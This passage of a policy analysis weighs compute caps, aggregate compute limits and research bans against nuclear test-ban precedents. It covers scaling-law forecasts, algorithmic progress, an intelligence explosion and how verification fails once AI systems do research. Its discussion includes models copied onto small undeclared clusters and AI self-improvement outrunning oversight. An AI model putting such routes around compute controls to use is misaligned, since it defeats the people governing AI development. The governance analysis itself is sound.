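Here C is the number of FLOP, and K and the exponent c again come from small runs. Suppose that a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP gives a loss of 3.00 and a run of 10²⁰ gives 2.80. If the floor is 2.00, the part of the loss above it has fallen from 1.00 to 0.80, so each hundredfold increase in computation reduces that part by a fifth. If there is no floor, each hundredfold increase reduces the whole loss by a fifteenth:

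| FLOP | Loss with a floor of 2.00 | Loss with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ (measured) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 10²² | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.51 | 2.44 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.41 | 2.28 |

Both versions fit the measured runs exactly and nearly agree at 10²² FLOP. By 10²⁶ they differ by 0.13, which is more than the total improvement the first version predicts between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. More small runs would help establish the floor, but the uncertainty would still grow with distance from the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that an error in the exponent widens the range of possible forecasts with every tenfold increase in compute.

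The forecasts can be very accurate in good conditions. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted a scaling law to particle physics models trained with up to 3×10¹⁸ FLOP. They then trained five larger models, one of them with 113 times as much computation as any run in the fit, and the law predicted the loss of all five to within 0.66 per cent. An extrapolation of similar size might let researchers limited to 10²⁴ FLOP predict the loss of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, although a law that works for particle data may not work as well for language.

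Extrapolations from smaller language models to larger ones have given similar results over shorter ranges. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to 221 language models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the loss of larger ones with an average error of about 1 per cent. For a different family of models, a curve with no minimum loss underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.5, a serious error of the kind shown in the table.

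Small runs can also mislead researchers about which methods to use. An influential 2020 study concluded that developers with more computation should enlarge their models much faster than their datasets. Two years later, another team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used the same computation but a quarter of the data. Many large models of the time, including GPT-3, had trained on too little text.

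Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Small-Scale Experiments* that researchers could have found this mistake under a strict cap. They argue that small experiments often fail because researchers don't search hard enough for good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. When they tried four combinations of settings for each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 256 combinations, models of 4 million to 34 million parameters gave a scaling law that was accurate for a model of 268 million. Each of the smallest models took less than an hour to train on a single chip.

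Lourie and colleagues nevertheless warn that small errors compound when researchers extend a law too far. New training methods are also hard to judge from small models alone. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes a method called ADANA that beat the standard method in small models. Its advantage grew with model size under one setting, reaching a saving of about 40 per cent of the computation, but shrank under another. Researchers would have to train fairly large models to be sure which setting was better.

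Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder still. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve reliably with scale. On other tasks, models may improve suddenly, get worse, or get worse and then recover. The better predictions are for runs only modestly larger than those used to make them. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecast benchmark accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average, for runs up to 6.7 times larger than those it fitted. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to make the forecasts instead and reduced the average error on 66 tasks from 3.56 to 1.99 points.

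A laboratory under a cap might be able to predict quite precisely the loss of a model it isn't allowed to train, without knowing whether that model would be dangerous. Weapons designers have an easier task in this respect, because they know what a warhead is supposed to do and need to find out whether it will work.

### What developers would keep

Like the weapons laboratories, AI developers would have an archive to check their predictions against. It would include the measurements, the datasets, and many of the finished models from large runs completed before the cap.

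This archive would help developers infer a model's capabilities from its loss. Lourie and colleagues describe evidence that models with the same loss have much the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. A developer that predicted a new method could reach a certain loss could therefore examine an older model with that loss to see what to expect. The comparison would become less reliable as datasets changed, and would be impossible for a loss lower than any earlier model had reached. Similarly, the nuclear archive is most useful for designs close to those the laboratories tested.

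Some records of past AI training are already public. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model from an open AI project, links to the project's other models, the data behind its scaling charts and the software that reproduces its training text. Governments have mostly kept the equivalent nuclear records secret. A new AI laboratory could therefore start with much of what earlier ones learned, unlike a state that has never tested a nuclear weapon.

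Researchers can use a finished large model to write or select training text for a smaller one, or train the smaller one to imitate it, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of a model called BERT and needed about 3 per cent of the computation used to train BERT. Old nuclear test data can help a designer understand a new warhead, but they can't supply any of its explosive power in the way that a large model can supply capabilities to a smaller one.

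Distillation makes the definition of a training run important. If a cap counted only the smaller model's training, a developer could use little compute to pass on much of what a pre-cap model had learned. Aguirre's broader definition would count the larger model's training as well. Even then, inspectors would need to know where the training text came from, and a great deal of text on the internet now comes from AI models.

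### How quickly would a cap lose its effect?

Suppose that a capability needs C FLOP today and that better methods divide this requirement by g every year. After t years it needs C ÷ gᵗ. It comes within the cap when:

t = ln(C ÷ cap) ÷ ln(g)

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for past progress. For a capability that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP and a cap of 10²⁴, the two ends of the range give:

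at 3-fold a year: ln(100) ÷ ln(3) = 4.61 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 4.2 years

at 60-fold a year: ln(100) ÷ ln(60) = 4.61 ÷ 4.09 ≈ 1.1 years

The rate of progress matters much more than the exact starting point, as some other estimates show:

| Yearly reduction in computation | Basis | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Small runs by Patel and Han | 10.2 | 15.3 |
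| 3-fold | Low end of Barnett's range | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | Best guess from Epoch AI | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | High end of Barnett's range | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The 3-fold figure comes from pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, lists three estimates of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold a year, which agree fairly well with that figure. But Epoch AI warns that such estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that one of them could be up to nine times too high. Its own best guess of 10-fold includes post-training and has an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

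The 60-fold figure comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on a set of benchmarks, and measured how fast the smallest training run reaching each score shrank. The weighted average was about 60-fold a year, but the median was 16-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which led one reader to call the method unreliable. Scher replied that even the low results were mostly above 3-fold, and the reader agreed that 3-fold was too low. Scher expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

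Scher measured catch-up, which means reaching a capability that a larger model already has. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier because developers know the capability is possible and can train on the larger model's output. A cap meant to prevent superintelligence has to block something nobody has built yet, so the 60-fold rate is probably too high for that purpose. It may still be a fair guide to how soon a capability from just before the cap would reappear in smaller models.

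All of these rates come from a period without a cap. Developers were training larger models every year, which gave them better teachers for small models and increased the value of methods that work best at scale. Without those larger models, progress might be considerably slower. But companies that could no longer compete on the size of their runs would have more reason to look for efficient methods. Barnett thinks scarcity could plausibly push researchers towards methods that take few resources to develop and suit smaller models. We have no data from capped AI research with which to estimate the net effect.

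Governments could lower the cap over time. At 3-fold progress a year, they would have to cut it by two thirds every year to keep blocking the same capabilities. A 10²⁴ FLOP cap would fall to about 10²² in a little over four years, and would then prohibit many runs that researchers now consider modest. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) recommends a moving threshold that would be simpler to administer, set each year at a percentile of the models released that year. This could work for deciding which developers must file reports, but if a ban kept every lawful run below the cap, the sizes of those runs would not show how capable the models had become.

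Lower caps are also harder to enforce. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²² after 8.4 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or after 2.2 years if it improves 60-fold a year. A cluster of 16 H100s, which Scher and colleagues would not require anyone to declare, could then reproduce it in about a week. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if progress continues until a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since governments can't make researchers forget a published method.

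### Improving a model without a larger pretraining run

Developers can also make a model more capable after pretraining. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A cap that counted only pretraining would not cover this kind of post-training, which Scher and colleagues would limit to 10²³ FLOP.

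A trained model can also do better if it has more time to reason before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. On that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match a conventional one trained with 10²⁵. Matching a conventional model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would then require only a further tenfold improvement, which would take 2.1 years instead of 4.2 at 3-fold yearly progress. The 10-fold and 60-fold rates already include some of the gain from reasoning, so making the same adjustment to them would count part of it twice.

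Longer reasoning uses more compute each time someone uses the model, and a per-run cap doesn't limit that compute. In 2024, before most developers had released reasoning models, Hooker made the same objection to the training thresholds in American and European rules. Barnett accepts that governments might have to monitor how people use models if longer reasoning made lawful models dangerous. Monitoring might be manageable if the reasoning took thousands of chips, because the owners would already have to declare clusters of that size, but it would be much harder if 16 chips were enough.

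## Would limiting total compute, or research itself, do more?

A per-run cap lets developers run smaller experiments and use their finished models as much as they like. An aggregate compute limit would restrict both, because both need hardware. How much this would slow research depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder, and the evidence on that is divided. Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research outright, whereas no nuclear test limit banned research itself.

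### What developers use their chips for

Developers run some models to write code and carry out research for their own staff rather than to serve customers. Public figures on how developers divide their compute between running models, experiments and final training runs are patchy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, which would make research a quarter of the two combined.

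In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures for the public to follow, including how a laboratory allocates its compute. In one week of July, research that AI systems carried out took about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute, and safety work took about 6 per cent, according to the company's own figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

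These numbers show that AI systems doing research already use a measurable share of the chips. But they describe two companies in different years and use different categories, so they aren't enough to estimate how much of a typical developer's compute a per-run cap would miss.

### Can a shortage of chips hold back AI researchers?

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, calls limited compute one of the strongest objections to this idea. AI researchers might produce any number of ideas, but they would still need chips to test them.

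Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, which relates output to inputs:

Y = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight given to compute. The number r determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − r). Plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other if the elasticity is above 1, but each is of little use without the other if it is below 1.

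Suppose that a = 0.5, compute stays fixed at 1, and labour grows from 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/L)

However large L becomes, the output never exceeds 2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to the square root of K × L, so a hundredfold rise in labour gives an output of 10. The last column uses 2.58, one of two estimates that Whitfill and Wu made for AI companies:

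| Research labour (L) | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| Ceiling | 2 | None | None |

The elasticity also determines how much output would fall if a government limited compute for experiments. Halving K while labour stayed at 100 would cut output by half at an elasticity of 0.5, by 29 per cent at 1, and by only about 3 per cent at 2.58.

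That calculation assumes that labour doesn't need chips. AI systems that do research need them, so a limit on total compute would restrict both inputs. If AI systems did nearly all the research, halving a developer's hardware would halve both K and L, and the formula would give half the output at any elasticity. The rate of progress might fall by less than half, because researchers duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a factor for this duplication, so that doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

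This is the best argument for limiting total hardware instead of only the size of each run. But it concerns a one-off cut, and better software would let the remaining chips run more AI researchers each year.

### What would make progress explode

Whitfill and Wu, economists at MIT and Yale, put the production function inside a second equation that describes how algorithms improve:

growth of A = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

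A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work. The exponent φ describes whether improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better (above 1) or harder (below 1). Whitfill and Wu then assume that an AI can replace a human researcher completely and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. Growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

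- With an elasticity below 1, φ must be greater than 1.
- With an elasticity of exactly 1, φ + (1 − a)λ must be greater than 1.
- With an elasticity above 1, φ + λ must be greater than 1.

If φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the sum in the last condition is 1.2, so progress explodes. At an elasticity of 1, the sum is only 0.8, so progress doesn't explode. At an elasticity below 1, φ alone would have to exceed 1 for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

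The elasticity estimate of 2.58 comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and labor were probably good substitutes.

Their second estimate assumed that researchers need to test methods on models close to the size of the largest ones, so it measured compute by how many such experiments a company could afford. Each FLOP had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so fast that these experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

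The two estimates are very far apart, and the data aren't good enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who don't do research.

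If the second estimate is right, a per-run cap on its own could have the awkward side effect of making near-frontier experiments plentiful. The largest models would stop growing, so the experiments needed to study them would stop requiring more compute. A developer with 100,000 H100s could complete about 3,000 runs a year just below a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, each about as large as the largest training run allowed. A limit on total compute would keep such experiments scarce.

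### Replies to the compute objection

People who doubt that compute would hold AI back argue that better researchers might need fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that extra labour could be used to choose and design experiments more carefully, or to learn more from small ones. Doubters also argue that if AI researchers became much more skilled as well as more numerous, the past behaviour of human researchers might be a poor guide to theirs.

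How much output can grow before reaching the ceiling in the table also depends on where research starts. With L and K both at 1, output can at most double. If labour is the scarcer input today, say L = 0.1, output starts at 0.18 and can grow elevenfold before reaching the same ceiling. If labour is plentiful, at L = 10, output can grow only another 10 per cent. Compute has been growing much faster than the number of researchers, so a shortage of labour is quite plausible.

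Davidson does not expect limited compute to rule out a dramatic acceleration. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a software-driven intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These are judgements based on a model, and the wide gap between them suggests that even people who expect an explosion think something will eventually slow it down.

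Later theoretical work has broken the problem into more parts but hasn't settled it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes five possible bottlenecks: human labour, data, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and compute for training. A limit on total compute would tighten the last three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* focuses on when AI can replace human thought in research, and its model omits shortages of compute for experiments and training.

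### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that, on tasks with clear answers, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

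METR measured this with a combined index of benchmark scores. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

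For compute limits, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its exact size. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because a per-run cap restricts training compute, these findings are evidence against relying on such a cap alone.

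Research compute is a different matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments, and those chips speed up progress too. Tadepalli uses this model:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

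Doubling progress requires about 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. After allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent and concludes that the evidence favours rules restricting research compute.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, so direct figures would be more convincing. The exponents also assume an elasticity of 1, the middle case in the table above. But METR's version is not evidence against an aggregate limit either, because if AI assistance caused most of the acceleration, that assistance also ran on chips.

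METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders know that METR saw no serious bottleneck, but they can't check how it looked for one.

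### How an aggregate limit could fail

A limit on total compute can easily be too high to restrict the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably lies outside the leading laboratories, though their compute has been growing faster than the world total. Suppose a country may hold 10 million H100-equivalents and its leading developer uses 1 million. The developer could buy or rent enough capacity to grow tenfold without putting the country over its limit. Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories to use a much larger share within a few years, and a national limit would then restrict them more directly. A separate limit for each developer would restrict them sooner.

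Better algorithms weaken an aggregate limit much as they weaken a per-run cap. If efficiency triples every year, then after four years a fixed stock of chips can do work that would have needed 81 times as many chips at the start. Adding warheads to existing missiles similarly got more from a fixed number of launchers. A hardware limit would also have to be very low to prevent researchers from finding such algorithms. Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the improvements in his catalogue.

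The limit would also restrict ordinary use. A developer that had to give up half its chips might cut its services to protect its research. The public would then bear most of the loss, and research would slow only slightly.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way around this. A company could keep its chips but would have to limit the share of its compute it uses to make AI more capable. In their illustration, with invented figures, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent goes to serving customers. The company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check them.

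A limit on the share alone would weaken as the company grew:

66 ÷ 20 = 3.3

Once the company had 3.3 times as many chips, it could use as much compute for capabilities research as it did before the limit. A government would need to cap the amount of compute used for that research as well as its share of the total, or stop the total from growing.

Companies could also evade the limit. Dean and Larsen worry most about research on outside computers and capabilities work that a company labels as something else. They think their basic system would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company with an allowance of 20 per cent might be using 26 per cent.

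Deciding what counts as capabilities work is difficult too. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect test. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat work that needs little computation as negligible. That is sensible for a rule about compute, but a quarter of the improvements in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no computation to develop.

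METR's work at Anthropic was supposed to include a similar check of how the company divided compute between capabilities and safety research. METR did not complete it because Anthropic changed the scope partway through, according to *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. If a willing company and a friendly evaluator could not finish the check, rival governments would probably find it harder.

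### Chinese developers under export controls

American export controls offer a partial test of what happens when some developers have far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by an even wider margin. Epoch AI considers this a huge handicap, partly because it makes experiments harder to run.

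Yet Chinese developers have stayed fairly close. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Compare that with how long a developer would need to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute through better algorithms alone:

at 3-fold progress a year: ln(10) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

at 10-fold progress a year: 1 year

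There are several reasons to be cautious about treating the six-month gap as evidence that scarce hardware slowed Chinese developers less than the compute figures would imply.

The two figures describe different companies. The nearest Chinese competitor may have had far more compute than Minimax or Zhipu, and a company may spend little because it lacks money as well as access to imported chips. Smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad also make it hard to know how much hardware any Chinese developer uses.

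Chinese developers were also catching up, and they could read American research and learn from American models. If an aggregate limit applied to everyone, there would be no unrestricted leader to copy. The Chinese experience is therefore better evidence about catching up with few chips than about reaching a new capability with them. We also can't tell from it how close Chinese developers would be without the controls.

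A global limit might slow the leading developers more than export controls have slowed the followers. It would also give both groups the same incentive to use compute efficiently, and Chinese developers have had more practice at that.

### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because better algorithms would gradually make any compute limit ineffective, and a single discovery could weaken it as much as several years of gradual progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that entirely different approaches to AI might need far fewer chips.

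Article VIII of their agreement therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation needed;
- ways of training AI across scattered sites, or of evading the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited kind. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, could continue as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

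The list of permitted techniques in Article IV supports this ban. Inspectors would compare the code for each monitored training run with the list, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. The check starts only at 10²² FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could repeat all the experiments behind the Transformer, about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, in 42 minutes:

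4×10¹⁹ ÷ 1.6×10¹⁶ = 2,500 seconds

The list would therefore do little to prevent a discovery, but it could stop a developer from openly using that discovery in a larger run.

### The precedent in nuclear secrecy

Scher and colleagues' main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their materials secret by default, until the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it was safe. This applied even to information that a private citizen worked out without ever seeing a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

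American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violated freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI methods would probably raise the same question and affect many more people.

The act is a reasonable precedent for controlling publication but a poor one for stopping research. Government laboratories kept designing weapons under it for decades, and secrecy helped them keep their discoveries from rivals. A closer American precedent for stopping research is the 1993 law against research on new low-yield warheads. Congress could enforce that law fairly easily because it paid for the laboratories that would have done the work.

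AI research is much more widely distributed. Private companies employ many of the leading researchers, and much of the knowledge is already public. Scher and colleagues accept that this makes broad prohibitions difficult. They also cite the US rules that treated cryptography as a military export until 1996. Those rules show that governments can restrict software and mathematics for a time, but cryptography eventually became an ordinary part of commerce.

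They suggest using incentives as well as penalties. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center helped former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful work, to make them less tempted to help other countries build weapons. Governments could similarly pay AI researchers to work on permitted subjects. A few thousand well-paid jobs would cost far less than the chips, though not every researcher would take one.

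### Checking what researchers are doing

Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Interviewing all 5,000 twice a year would take about 40 interviews every working day, which two large governments could manage.

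The number grows quickly if more people are counted as able to do the research. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and interviewing them at the same rate would take 560 interviews a day. Tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Limiting the checks to top researchers makes sense only if newcomers are unlikely to make important discoveries.

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal a large programme, because somebody in it may object or want a reward. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect both methods to be effective and note that they have strong precedents. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret project without anyone noticing their absence. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and states that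 keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research.

A few people with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Scher and colleagues concede this about research into alternative approaches to AI, which are among the developments they most fear.

### When AI systems do the research

These checks depend on human researchers being few, well known and able to talk. AI systems that do research remove that advantage, and Barnett says restrictions aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective. A model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run, so somebody could copy a model that is good at research onto a cluster too small to need declaring.

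METR found that AI still mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and has not replaced them, according to DoNews. But the writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such extrapolations are uncertain, but if this one is right, there is little time to develop verification methods, many of which would take years.

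Inspectors would have to monitor what finished models were doing. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult because it requires finding every copy of a model. They suggest keeping models inside secure data centres and watching those sites closely. This approach can't work for models that anyone can already download. Barnett puts the top open models at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive.

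An aggregate compute limit would still be useful here, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer AI systems as researchers. But the limit would have to cover even the clusters of fewer than 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared.

Another option, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to design AI systems to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the models of the time after a few years of development, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. This approach would also require every developer of a capable model to cooperate.

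Anthropic has tried something related. When it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it said it had held back some abilities that could directly speed up AI development, including improving language model architectures and making calculations run faster on AI chips. DoNews reports that Anthropic kept these abilities at roughly the level of an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The company said the restrictions had not affected the model's ability to write software on its own, which is a large part of what AI researchers need it for.
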